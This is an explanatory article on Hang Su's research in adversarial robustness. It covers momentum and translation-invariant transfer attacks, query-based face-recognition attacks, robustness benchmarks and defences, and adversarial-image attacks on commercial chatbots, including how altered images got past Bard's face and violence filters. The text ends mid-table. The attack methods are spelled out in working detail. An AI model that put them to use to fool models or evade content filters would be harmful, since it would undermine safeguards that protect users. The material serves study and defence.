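# Su Hang on adversarial robustness and trustworthy AI

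## Su Hang's career and the first attack methods, to 2019

Su Hang (苏航), who publishes as Hang Su, is a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Much of his research concerns adversarial robustness, which is how well a neural network withstands small changes to its input that are designed to make it fail. He took his three degrees in electronic engineering at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, finishing the doctorate in 2014. In his early papers, he worked with Takeo Kanade and others on picking out cells in microscope images, and with colleagues in Shanghai on the movement of crowds in video. At Tsinghua he joined the group of Jun Zhu, a machine learning professor, and the two jointly supervise doctoral students, including Lingxuan Wu (吴凌轩).

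Su's rank differs between sources. One Tsinghua University page titled *Hang Su* lists him as an associate professor, while a second page with the same title and otherwise the same text lists him as an assistant professor. Neither page lists a paper later than 2019. The *Hang Su* biography from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, must be more recent, since it mentions his role at a 2022 conference. It lists him as an associate professor and as chair of the working group for IEEE 7018, a standard on the safety of pretrained generative models.

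At least ten other researchers share his name. The computer science bibliography dblp distinguishes them by number and lists him as *Hang Su 0006*, but ML Anthology's entry for *Su, Hang* mixes his papers with a namesake's work on logo detection. His own papers cover much more than attacks. He co-authored RDT-1B, a model that controls two-armed robots; Grounding DINO, which finds objects in a picture from a text description; and several generative models for images and 3D shapes.

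### Basic concepts

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label. An adversarial example is a picture that somebody has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier returns the wrong label. According to the Tsinghua University machine learning group's project page, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (for Deep Learning)* (2026), people cannot perceive the change. Human perception is hard to express as a formula, so researchers usually use a perturbation budget instead, written ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make. In most of the work below, ε limits the change to each pixel value separately. With ε = 16 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, an attacker may change every pixel value by up to 16 in either direction.

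In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can use them to compute the gradient, which makes these attacks easy. A classifier's loss is a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the correct label, and the gradient lists how fast the loss would rise if each pixel value increased slightly. The attacker raises the values of pixels with a positive gradient entry and lowers those with a negative one. This increases the loss until the predicted label changes.

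A black-box attacker does not have the target model's parameters and so cannot compute its gradient. The usual workaround is to make an adversarial example on a surrogate model, which the attacker can inspect, and then try it on the target. This often works, even when the two models have different architectures. This tendency, called transferability, is why adversarial examples matter outside the laboratory, since companies rarely publish the parameters of the systems they sell. Su's group later used transferability to attack commercial chatbots.

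By 2017 there were two standard ways to use the gradient. The fast gradient sign method, from Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, moves every pixel value by the full ε in one step, in the direction of the gradient's sign. The iterative version, from Alexey Kurakin and colleagues, takes many small steps and computes a fresh gradient at each. The iterative method succeeds against the surrogate almost every time, but its examples usually transfer worse than those of the single-step method, which is much weaker on the surrogate.

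### The momentum attack

In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) proposed a small change to the iterative method that largely removed the trade-off. Su is the fourth of seven authors on the paper, which appeared in 2018 at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. The first author, Yinpeng Dong, was then a doctoral student of Zhu's. He is now an assistant professor at Tsinghua University's College of AI, according to the university's *Yinpeng DONG* page. He is also first author of the two 2019 papers described below.

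The change is to remember earlier gradients. Optimisers that train neural networks already did this under the name of momentum: they keep a running total of past gradients and follow the total, which carries them over small bumps and through narrow valleys. Dong and colleagues did the same to the picture instead of to the network. Let T be the number of steps and α = ε/T the size of each, so that the steps together can never exceed the budget. The running total g starts at zero. At each step the attacker

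1. computes the gradient of the loss at the current picture;
2. divides it by the sum of its absolute values;
3. multiplies the running total by a decay factor μ and adds the result of the division;
4. moves each pixel value by α in the direction of the sign of the new total.

In symbols, with J for the loss and x for the picture:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇J(xₜ) / ‖∇J(xₜ)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The size of the gradient varies a great deal from one step to the next, so without the division a single large gradient could dominate the total. The method ignores past gradients when μ = 0, which makes it the plain iterative method, and counts them all equally when μ = 1.

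The effect is visible in an image of two pixels. Suppose μ = 1, each step moves a pixel by 1, the budget is at least 3, and three successive gradients, after the division, are (0.6, 0.4), (0.7, −0.3) and (0.8, 0.2).

| Step | Gradient after division | Move by its sign alone | Running total | Move with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (+1, +1) | (0.6, 0.4) | (+1, +1) |
| 2 | (0.7, −0.3) | (+1, −1) | (1.3, 0.1) | (+1, +1) |
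| 3 | (0.8, 0.2) | (+1, +1) | (2.1, 0.3) | (+1, +1) |
| Sum | | (3, 1) | | (3, 3) |

The second pixel makes the difference. Its gradient turns negative once, and the plain method takes a step back. The running total is still slightly positive at that point, so momentum keeps going. (The example holds the gradients fixed for both methods. In a real attack the two pictures differ after the second step, and so would their third gradients.)

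Dong and colleagues start from the idea that adversarial examples transfer because different models learn similar decision boundaries around a given picture. But each network also has odd pockets near the picture where it alone goes wrong. The plain iterative method follows every local turn of the surrogate's gradient, so it easily ends up in one of these pockets, where an example fools only the surrogate. A running total of the gradients averages out the turns and keeps the direction common to many of them. This steadier direction is more likely to cross a boundary that other models share. The paper compares poor transfer to overfitting, because the attacker "trains" a picture on one model, and transfer to a new model is the equivalent of generalising to new data.

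Two of the paper's measurements fit this account. Successive changes to the picture point in more similar directions with momentum than without it. As the number of steps rises from 1 to 10, the plain method's success against other models gradually falls, while the momentum method's stays high.

The paper also mentions a simpler explanation, that the momentum attack may transfer better just because it changes the picture more. Steps in the same direction add up, so the attack ends further from the original picture while staying within the same per-pixel limit. In the two-pixel example, the straight-line distance is about 4.2 with momentum and 3.2 without. The appendix repeats the tests with a limit on straight-line distance, and momentum still does better. This doesn't settle the matter, because fixed-length steps in the same direction still travel further than steps that zigzag. The experiments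 clearly show that momentum helps, but they give less clear evidence of how much of the improvement comes from avoiding the pockets.

The main test used 1,000 pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The models classified all 1,000 correctly before the attack. The budget was 16, the iterative methods took 10 steps, and μ was 1, close to the value that had worked best. The table shows the share of pictures that each model misclassified when the surrogate was Inception v3, a Google image classifier.

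| Method | Inception v3 (the surrogate) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 | Inception-ResNet v2 with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% | 4.8% |
| Plain iterative | 100.0% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% | 4.1% |
| Momentum | 100.0% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% | 7.8% |

The authors repeated this with each of the other three ordinary models as the surrogate. Over all twelve pairs of surrogate and ordinary target, momentum succeeded on 36% to 70% of pictures, the single step on 25% to 35%, and the plain iterative method on 16% to 38%. Momentum had the highest success rate in every pair, while the plain method beat the single step in only two.

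The momentum attack was weakest against the model in the last column of the table. That model had gone through ensemble adversarial training, a defence from Florian Tramèr and colleagues that adds adversarial examples made on several other models to the training data. The momentum attack succeeded about twice as often as the plain method against this model, but still failed in most cases.

Attacking several surrogates at once helped a good deal. Dong and colleagues averaged the models' raw scores, before conversion to probabilities, and attacked the average. With three ordinary surrogates, 87.9% of the examples fooled Inception v3, which was not among them. They then held out each of the three adversarially trained models in turn and used the remaining six models as surrogates. The success rates against the held-out models were 37.6%, 40.3% and 23.3%. These results showed that the defence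 did not stop transfer, though the surrogates in each test included two models with the same kind of defence.

The method also won both attack tracks of a competition at NIPS 2017, the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. The organisers tested every attack's pictures against every submitted defence. This is more convincing than the results in the paper's own tables, because other teams had built the defences and had good reason to make them work.

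The image classifiers in the table are now old, but researchers still use the momentum attack as a baseline. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) applies a further refinement to it and to seven later attacks of the same family. The refined momentum attack has a higher average success rate than the 2017 original on all the models tested.

### The translation-invariant attack

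In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), with Su as third of four authors, turned to defended models. They began by asking why adversarial examples made on ordinary models failed to transfer to them. They plotted which parts of a picture each model relied on to classify it. Ordinary models relied on much the same regions, but defended models relied on different ones, either because they had been trained on different data or because they altered the picture before classifying it. An example tuned to the regions that matter to an ordinary surrogate therefore had little effect on a defended target.

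To fix this, they made the example less sensitive to position. The attacker raises a weighted sum of the losses on many copies of the picture, rather than the loss on a single picture. Each copy is shifted by a few pixels, and larger shifts get smaller weights. Done directly, this takes a lot of computation, because shifts of up to seven pixels in each direction give 15 × 15 = 225 copies, and each would need its own gradient at every step.

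The attacker can avoid computing a separate gradient for each shifted copy of a picture, because convolutional networks, the type under attack, give nearly the same output when a picture moves by a few pixels. In a test on 1,000 pictures shifted by up to 10 pixels each way, the loss changed smoothly. If a shifted copy is nearly the same input as the original, its gradient is nearly the same too, and the attacker only has to shift that gradient back into place. The attacker therefore computes one gradient on the unshifted picture, makes shifted copies of the gradient, and takes their weighted average.

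This averaging is an ordinary blur, or in mathematical terms a convolution with a kernel W that holds the weights. For the single-step method the new rule is

x_adv = x + ε · sign(W ∗ ∇J(x))

where ∗ stands for the convolution. If one pixel has a gradient that disagrees with all its neighbours, the neighbours outvote it, and the resulting noise has broad patches where it used to have fine speckle. Momentum averages gradients over successive steps, while the blur averages them over neighbouring pixels. The two combine without trouble, since the attacker can blur each gradient before adding it to the running total. The authors settled on a bell-shaped kernel of 15 × 15 pixels, having found that success stopped rising beyond that size.

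For the main test they used four ordinary models together as surrogates, a budget of 16, and eight published defences as targets. Three of the eight were adversarially trained models and the other five cleaned or altered the picture in some way before classification. The averages over the eight defences are:

| Attack | Without the blur | With the blur |
|---|---|---|
| Single step | 21% | 36% |
| Momentum | 46% | 73% |
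| Momentum with diverse inputs | 62% | 82% |

Diverse inputs, a method from Cihang Xie and colleagues, randomly resizes and pads the picture before computing each gradient. The much-quoted 82% success rate comes from combining this method with the blur, which added only the last 20 points. The blur's contribution also varied by defence. Against JPEG compression, diverse inputs alone already succeeded 82.5% of the time, and the blur added less than a point. Against the winning defence from the NIPS 2017 competition, a network that removes noise before classification, the blur raised the success rate from 57.7% to 82.6%. The group was breaking its own defence, since five of that defence's six authors, including Dong and Zhu, also wrote the momentum paper.

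None of the surrogates had any defence, which makes this a harder test than the one in the momentum paper and the result more worrying. Dong and colleagues concluded that the defences were "far from real security", and the results support that for these eight at this budget. But 16 was the largest budget the competition had allowed, and results at a single budget are little guide to how a defence behaves under smaller changes. The group studied that question in its 2020 benchmark.

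### The attack on face recognition

An attacker can also fool a closed system without a surrogate, by sending it pictures and learning from its answers. *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Dong, Su and colleagues, 2019) studies the hardest case, where the system returns only a decision, such as "same person" or "different person", with no score to show how close the decision was. Three of the seven authors were at Tencent AI Lab, and Dong did most of the work there as an intern.

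Without a score, the attacker cannot tell which small changes to the picture help, because a small change normally leaves the answer the same. The attack therefore starts from a picture that already gets the answer the attacker wants, and moves it bit by bit towards the attacker's face while keeping that answer. To impersonate someone, it starts from that person's photograph, which the system already accepts as the "same person". To avoid recognition, which the paper calls dodging, it can start from random noise. At each query the attacker adds a small random change and keeps it only if the picture still fools the system and is now closer to the attacker's face.

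Purely random changes would be too slow. A face picture has 112 × 112 × 3 = 37,632 values, and with so many, almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to the one the attacker needs. Su and his co-authors prove that the chance of a useful step shrinks at least as fast as one over the square of the number of values. They therefore bias every step towards the original face. They also search a coarser 45 × 45 grid and enlarge the result, change only a twentieth of the coordinates at a time, and favour coordinates that have helped in earlier steps.

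With 5,000 queries to each of three leading face recognition models, the attack made changes about 30 times smaller, in mean squared error, than the next best method did. About 2,000 queries were enough to produce a picture that looked the same as the original. The advantage is speed, since an older method, the boundary attack, had almost caught up in many of the tests after 100,000 queries. Speed would matter to an attacker who pays for each query or risks being noticed.

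The authors also tested the attack on Tencent's commercial face verification service, using ten pairs of photographs of different people. Within 10,000 queries per pair, they got the service to accept each altered face as the other person. The service returns a similarity score, so the authors set a threshold of 90 to decide what counted as a match. The attack required much larger changes than it had on the research models. A typical pixel value moved by about 13 levels out of 255, compared with fewer than 2 for ArcFace, one of the three research models, after the same number of queries. Competing methods needed more than 30. Ten pairs are too few to estimate a success rate, and the attacker uploads a file, which is easier than standing in front of a camera.

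## Measuring and improving robustness, 2020 to 2024

A success rate depends on the attack as much as on the model. When an attack fails, either no harmful change exists within the budget or the attack did not find it, and the score is the same in both cases. For years, researchers published defences that withstood existing attacks, and other researchers soon broke them with better ones.

Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020) give an extreme example in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*. They trained a network on adversarial examples from the single-step gradient method and tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. With a budget of 8 out of 255, the network classified 79.86% of the pictures correctly under a single-step attack but only 0.12% under a 20-step attack. The usual cause of such results is gradient masking. The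 gradient near the picture becomes flat, jagged or random, so an attack that follows it fails even though harmful changes still exist nearby.

The published numbers were also hard to compare. *RoBIC* (2021), a later benchmark, called it a cliché that no two papers reported the same statistics for the same attack on the same model.

### The 2020 benchmark

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) ran 15 attacks against 16 defence models under common settings, by their own count. That count includes three attacks twice, once as white-box attacks and once as transfer attacks, and two ordinary networks with no defence, used for comparison. Half of the models were for CIFAR-10 and half for ImageNet. Su is the fifth of seven authors. The paper appeared at CVPR in 2020 with "on Image Classification" added to its title.

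The benchmark covers white-box attacks, transfer attacks and two kinds of query attack, one where the attacker gets the model's probabilities and one where the attacker gets only the predicted label. It uses adapted white-box attacks against defences that hide or randomise their gradients, either substituting an approximate gradient or averaging over the randomness.

Earlier papers usually gave a model's accuracy at one budget. Dong and colleagues plot two curves instead. The first shows accuracy against budget. For each picture, they find the smallest budget at which the attack fools the model, and the accuracy at a budget ε is the share of pictures that need more than ε. The second shows accuracy at a fixed budget against attack strength, meaning the number of steps or queries. Two models may both end at 0%, but one that gets there after 100 steps takes more effort to attack than one that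 gets there after 10.

Two invented models show why one budget isn't enough:

| Budget (out of 255) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 84% |
| 4 | 75% | 68% |
| 8 | 55% | 52% |
| 12 | 30% | 37% |
| 16 | 5% | 22% |

Model A is more robust at 8 and model B is more robust at 12, so a paper that tests only at 8 will rank them differently from one that tests only at 12, even though both measurements are correct.

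The benchmark contains a real case of this. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that explicitly balances clean and robust accuracy, beat the standard version by 56.8% to 48.3% under the plain iterative attack at a budget of 8. It was still ahead at a budget of about 13, but behind at about 38. That is nearly five times the budget either model was trained for, so the reversal matters little to anyone who only worries about invisible changes. It still shows that calling one model more robust than another is of little use unless the budget is stated.

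Adversarially trained models were the most robust in the benchmark. They also held up fairly well when changes to the input were limited by straight-line distance, which their training had not used. The performance of defences that relied on randomness depended on what the attacker knew. One that adds random noise inside the network kept 79.7% accuracy against an attack that estimates the gradient from queries, because the noise made the estimates unreliable. It kept only 23.5% against a white-box attack. JPEG compression kept 3.2% against the same white-box attack.

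The group's momentum attack again transferred better than the plain iterative attack on ImageNet, but no better on CIFAR-10. The group suggests that ImageNet's larger images give the plain attack more room to overfit the surrogate model.

### Training against a distribution of attacks

Since adversarial training had come out best, the obvious next step was to improve it. It is a min-max problem:

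min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ max over δᵢ of L(f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ), where no entry of δᵢ exceeds ε in size

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, xᵢ for one of n training pictures, yᵢ for its label, δᵢ for the change to the picture and L for the loss. In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the change that raises the loss most. The trainer then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the changed pictures, which is the outer problem. Training alternates between the two, batch by batch. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so the trainer usually runs projected gradient descent (PGD), the plain iterative attack from a random starting point.

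This has a weakness. The network only practises on the changes that one algorithm happens to find, and PGD's examples tend to end up close together even from different starting points. Dong and colleagues therefore let the attacker choose a whole probability distribution p over changes:

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ max over pᵢ of { E[L(f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ)] + λ·H(pᵢ) }

The first term in the braces is the average loss over changes drawn from pᵢ. An average can't exceed the maximum, so with this term alone, the attacker would put all the probability on the single worst change, which is ordinary adversarial training. The second term prevents this by adding the distribution's entropy, H, which grows as the distribution spreads out, with a weight set by λ.

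Suppose only two changes are possible, with losses of 2.0 and 1.9. With λ = 0, the attacker always chooses the first. With λ = 0.1, the attacker does best by choosing the first 73% of the time and the second 27%, and with λ = 1 the split is almost even. The network then has to learn to resist both changes.

The paper's main version models the distribution for each picture as a bell curve for every pixel value, with a learned centre and width. A squashing function keeps every change within the budget. Each attack step draws five random samples, so training takes about five times as long as PGD training with the same number of steps. Two variants save time by training a second network to generate the changes, but this slightly reduces robustness.

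On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8, robust accuracy rose from 48.26% with ordinary adversarial training to 50.56%. Robust accuracy counts only the pictures that the network classified correctly under every white-box attack in the test. Accuracy on clean pictures stayed at about 87%, compared with 94.81% for a network with no defence. Robust accuracy also rose by two to three points on CIFAR-100 and on a set of house-number photographs.

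The gain from distributional training is consistent but small, and it shrinks against a better baseline. Another experiment used a somewhat larger network and another group's training settings, including early stopping. Under a 100-step PGD attack, ordinary adversarial training then reached 54.20% accuracy and the distributional version 55.01%. Ordinary adversarial training had reached only 49.40% under the same attack in the main experiment, so the new settings and larger network improved accuracy several times more than the distributional method did.

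Su is the fourth of five authors on the preprint. The conference version lists him last, according to the reference in the survey *Adversarial Training* (2024).

### Classifying with a diffusion model

Adversarial training mostly protects against the kind of input change used in training. Su and his co-authors tried a classifier without adversarial training in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023), which appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, in 2024.

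A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a program adds random noise to a picture and the model has to predict that noise. Many diffusion models also take a class label as a hint, and the right hint should make the prediction easier. This is enough to build a classifier:

1. Add noise to the picture.
2. Predict the noise once for each class, with that class as the hint.
3. Measure the error of each prediction.
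4. Average the errors over many noise levels, which gives one loss per class.

The class with the lowest loss wins.

Bayes' rule turns the losses into probabilities. The probability of a class given the picture is proportional to the probability of the picture given the class, times how common the class is. Chen and colleagues treat all classes as equally common, so that last factor cancels. A diffusion model doesn't give the probability of a picture directly, but its loss provides a lower bound on the logarithm of that probability. The authors use the bound as if it were the true value:

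p(y | x) = exp(−loss_y) / Σₖ exp(−lossₖ)

Suppose the losses are 2.0 for "cat", 2.5 for "dog" and 3.0 for "frog". The exponentials of the negative losses are 0.135, 0.082 and 0.050, which add up to 0.267. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, so the answer is "cat".

A diffusion model used as a classifier should be robust because it has to account for the whole picture, whereas an ordinary classifier only has to find features that separate the classes, and some of those are easy to tamper with. A calculation supports this, with an ideal diffusion model reaching 100% robust accuracy. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the ideal model is fitted to both the training and test pictures, and it labels an input by its closeness to pictures it already has.

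The real model reached only 35.94% at a budget of 8, well below adversarial training. The authors therefore added a clean-up stage. Before classification, five small steps change the picture so that the diffusion model can denoise it more easily with no class hint. These steps have the same budget, so they can change each pixel value by at most 8. They use the same running total of normalised gradients as the group's momentum attack, but to repair the picture.

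The table shows accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 pictures. The straight-line limit is on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Method | Clean | Each pixel value within 8/255 | Straight-line distance within 0.5 | Slight warping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with extra generated pictures | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 2.93% |
| DiffPure (diffusion clean-up, then an ordinary classifier) | 90.97% | 44.53% | 72.65% | 12.89% |
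| Diffusion classifier alone | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% | 93.55% |
| Diffusion classifier with clean-up | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% | 89.45% |

The lead of 4.77 points over adversarial training comes to about 24 pictures. The warping column is more striking and a little suspicious, because the attack caused no additional errors in the plain diffusion classifier. That could be real robustness, or the attack may not work properly on this kind of model.

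### Hidden gradients and certified bounds

This suspicion applies to the whole approach, because the clean-up stage is random and runs its own optimisation, and many earlier defences of this type had only hidden their gradients. In a recent example, DiffPure's robust accuracy fell from 71.29% to 44.53% when Chen and colleagues attacked it with exact gradients.

They attacked their own defence in several ways. The main attack, which gave the 75.67%, runs the clean-up normally but computes the gradient as if the clean-up had left the picture unchanged. A second attack, which was slightly less effective, looked for pictures that fool the classifier and are already easy to denoise, so that the clean-up would not change them. The most direct test is to compute the exact gradient through the clean-up, but this takes so much memory that they could only do it with one clean-up step instead of five.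 With one step, the exact gradient left 69.53% and the approximate one 69.92%. The close match is reassuring, but the approximation ignores the clean-up when computing the gradient, so it could become less accurate with five steps.

One result in the appendix supports the sceptics. The researchers put the clean-up stage in front of an ordinary classifier and tested two versions. Robust accuracy was 2.34% when each step averaged over all noise levels and 71.68% when each step picked one level at random. They argue that the randomness smooths the loss and doesn't mislead the attack, but hidden gradients could produce the same jump. The diffusion classifier itself seems to depend much less on this randomness, since it kept 73.24% robust accuracy with the averaged clean-up.

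Because of such doubts, the field's main leaderboard, *RobustBench*, excludes defences of this kind. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set it up to test all models with the same set of white-box and black-box attacks, called AutoAttack. The leaderboard's rules, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, bar randomness and optimisation loops because defences that use them often make gradient attacks harder without improving robustness much. The 75.67% is therefore not comparable with leaderboard scores.

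A mathematical guarantee would avoid the problem, since it holds for every attack, including those not yet invented. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) prove two such guarantees in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, a NeurIPS paper with Su as sixth of seven authors. The first limits how fast the diffusion classifier's output can change as the picture changes, so a small change cannot alter the label if the top class has a large enough lead. This guarantee covers only small changes to the picture, up to a distance of 0.156 on average.

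The second guarantee uses randomised smoothing, an existing technique. The classifier votes on thousands of noisy copies of the picture, and the size of the majority determines how far an attacker can move the picture without changing the winner:

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

R is the safe straight-line distance and σ is the amount of noise. p_A and p_B are cautious estimates of the winner's and runner-up's shares of the votes, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 90% and 10%, R is about 0.64. The original diffusion classifier is designed for clean pictures, so the researchers derived new versions of the loss for noisy ones.

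The best version certified 82.2% of 512 CIFAR-10 images at a distance of 0.25, 70.7% at 0.5 and 54.5% at 0.75. At the two shorter distances, it beat the previous best method by about six percentage points, although that method used extra training data.

These bounds only partly answer the objection. They show that a diffusion classifier can be robust without hiding anything, but they don't certify the 75.67%. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 moves it a straight-line distance of about 1.74, far beyond 0.75. The certified classifier is also a different one, which takes a vote over noisy copies and has no clean-up stage.

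Both methods are expensive. The diffusion classifier with clean-up takes 1.43 seconds per picture on one graphics card, compared with 0.01 seconds for an adversarially trained network. That is already the fast version, in which a modified network handles all ten classes in one pass. With a separate pass for each class, it takes 9.86 seconds. Certification is far slower. The best results used 10,000 noisy copies, 1,000 noise levels and ten classes, which multiply to 100 million network evaluations per picture. (The paper gives a billion, ten times what its own formula yields.)

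### CIFAR-10 in 2025 and 2026

Progress on the leaderboard seems to have slowed. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed all 98 RobustBench models for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8 and found none newer than 2024. The best one classified 75.28% of pictures correctly under AutoAttack and 93.6% of clean pictures. It therefore still misclassifies about a quarter of pictures after changes that are hard to see, on a dataset where the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5%. Robust models also still tend to be less accurate on clean pictures. The 96 that Bunzel could match to an ordinary network of the same or a similar design scored 7.6 points lower on average.

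AutoAttack, too, has a blind spot. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Su and Zhu, examines a defence that adds a "dummy" twin for every class, so a CIFAR-10 network has 20 outputs instead of ten. Training steers clean cat pictures towards "cat" and adversarial ones towards the cat's twin. When the network is in use, the twin also counts as "cat", so the final answer is still right.

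Suppose a cat picture scores 5 for "cat", 3 for the cat's twin and 2 for "dog". A standard attack aims only to make some other class outscore "cat". It might lower "cat" to 1 and raise the twin to 4, which meets that goal, but the network still answers "cat" because it counts the twin as "cat". The new attack lowers "cat" and its twin together, with more weight on whichever is higher, until a different real class has the top score.

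The strongest dummy-class model in the test scored 58.61% under AutoAttack, which took 4,900 steps. The new attack cut this to 32.01% with 100 steps and to 29.52% with 1,000. Two other models with the same defence fell from 57.18% to 31.32% and from 50.18% to 39.83%. Both new scores for the strongest model are well below the 48.26% that ordinary adversarial training reached in the group's 2020 paper, although the networks and attacks differ.

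All three models use the same defence method, so the result doesn't cast doubt on leaderboard scores for networks without dummy classes. But AutoAttack is fixed and public, so anyone who designs a defence can find out what it misses. RobustBench therefore also accepts results from adaptive attacks by outside researchers.

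## Tests of multimodal and reasoning models, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, companies were starting to let their chatbots accept pictures as well as text. These multimodal models were far larger than the classifiers Su's group had attacked until then, and the group wanted to know whether they were also vulnerable to adversarial images. A typical multimodal model consists mainly of a vision encoder, which turns the picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a language model, which writes an answer from the embedding and the user's question.

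### The attack on Bard

In *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered 100 pictures from the NIPS 2017 competition, changing each pixel value by at most the usual 16 out of 255. Su is the eighth of nine authors. The team computed the changes using only open surrogate models, then asked Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, to describe each picture. They also tried the same pictures on three other commercial chatbots. An attack counted as a success only if the chatbot misidentified the main object, not if it just got the colour or background wrong.

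| Chatbot | Main object wrong | Refused to answer | Main object wrong, unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard (Google) | 22% | 5% | 0% |
| Bing Chat (Microsoft) | 26% | 30% | 2% |
| GPT-4V (OpenAI) | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| ERNIE Bot (Baidu) | 86% | 0% | 4% |

The tests took place in September and October 2023, and the companies have since replaced all four systems, so the rates don't describe current ones. The rates were also imprecise. With 100 pictures, the gap between Bard and Bing Chat could easily be chance. Bing Chat's rate looks better than GPT-4V's, but Bing Chat refused 30 pictures because it detected noise in them. GPT-4V answered for 55 pictures without naming a wrong object, compared with 44 for Bing Chat.

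The group tried two kinds of attack on Bard. The one in the table pushes the picture's embedding away from the original. The other targets the final text and succeeded only 10% of the time. Dong and colleagues think this is because vision encoders are similar, while commercial language models are very different from the smaller open ones. If so, a larger language model offers little protection, since it can't describe a picture correctly from a wrong embedding.

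Using several surrogates helped here too. In a test on 20 pictures, attacks made on a single encoder fooled Bard at most once, attacks on two encoders fooled it two or three times, and attacks on all three fooled it four times.

Bard also had filters that rejected pictures of human faces and violent or pornographic content. After the group altered 100 violent or pornographic pictures, 36 got past the filter. The face filter did better, letting through 4 of 100 high-resolution portraits and 8 of 100 smaller ones at the budget of 16. At twice that budget, it let through 7 of the high-resolution portraits and 38 of the smaller ones. The authors write that both filters "can be easily evaded", which is fair for the violence and pornography filter but too strong for the face filter.

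### A weakness common to many models

The attack on Bard used an idea that the group had published a few months earlier. Until then, attackers with several surrogates had mostly averaged the models' outputs and attacked the average, as the momentum paper did. But a change to the picture may shift the average by fooling one surrogate badly while hardly affecting another, and then it isn't clear what it will do to a third model.

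Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, asked what kind of change is likely to fool a model the attacker has never seen. Su is the fifth of the paper's six authors. For each model i there is some nearby altered picture pᵢ that fools it best. If the attacker uses a different picture x, the attack on that model falls short by roughly

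½ (x − pᵢ)ᵀ Hᵢ (x − pᵢ)

where Hᵢ describes how sharply the loss curves around pᵢ. With a single pixel, this is half the curvature times the squared distance. If the curvature is 2 and the distance is 3, the shortfall is 9. Halving the curvature reduces it to 4.5, and halving the distance reduces it to 2.25.

The attacker therefore wants a picture that is close to every surrogate's best point, in a region where the loss is flat. Chen and colleagues call this a common weakness. An unseen model probably has its own best point nearby, and in a flat region, missing that point slightly does little harm to the attack. The derivation assumes that flatness and distance are unrelated, which Chen and colleagues consider reasonable but don't prove. Their plots show flatter regions and closer best points for the new attack than for the momentum attack.

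They used six surrogates to test the method on 31 image classifiers, many of them with defences. At a perturbation budget of 16, its strongest version fooled most of the ordinary classifiers more than 99% of the time. Against the best defended models, adding the method to the momentum attack raised success by about 30 percentage points. Some of the gain comes from a good choice of surrogates, because two of the six were adversarially trained and the part of the method that searches for nearby optima helped most when the target resembled a surrogate.

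A later theoretical paper from another group, *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024), gives an upper bound on how much effectiveness an attack loses when it moves to a new model. It splits this loss into one part for the surrogate models' vulnerability and another for their diversity, and shows a trade-off between the two.

The Bard paper also discusses defences. Its authors doubted that adversarial training would suit large models, partly because it often takes about ten times as long as ordinary training. Zhu mentioned the extra training time and the loss of accuracy in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientists’ attack on ChatGPT shows how criminals can use weak spots*. The authors preferred to clean each picture before it reaches the model, for instance with a diffusion model. However, the group's own common-weakness attack succeeded 97.5% of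 the time against DiffPure, which cleans pictures this way.

### Five aspects of trust

In *MultiTrust*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested 21 multimodal models, four of them proprietary, on 32 tasks covering five aspects of trustworthiness. The tasks use about 23,000 image-text pairs. Su is one of the paper's 13 authors.

| Aspect | What the tests check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Whether answers match the facts | Questions about optical illusions |
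| Robustness | Whether answers hold up when the input is unusual or altered | Captions for adversarial examples |
| Safety | Whether the model avoids harmful output | A harmful request written inside a picture |
| Fairness | Whether the model avoids stereotypes and biased preferences | Judging professional competence from photographs |
| Privacy | Whether the model protects personal data | A request for a celebrity's private details |

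Some of the tasks don't need a picture. The researchers asked the same question as plain text, with an unrelated picture, such as random noise or a block of colour, and with a relevant one. In one of these tasks, the earlier conversation contains somebody's private details and the model should refuse to repeat them. The table shows how often two of the models refused.

| Model | Text only | With an unrelated picture | With a relevant picture |
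|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 51.0% | 25.7% | 1.5% |
| MiniGPT-4 (built on Llama 2) | 100.0% | 66.8% | 24.0% |

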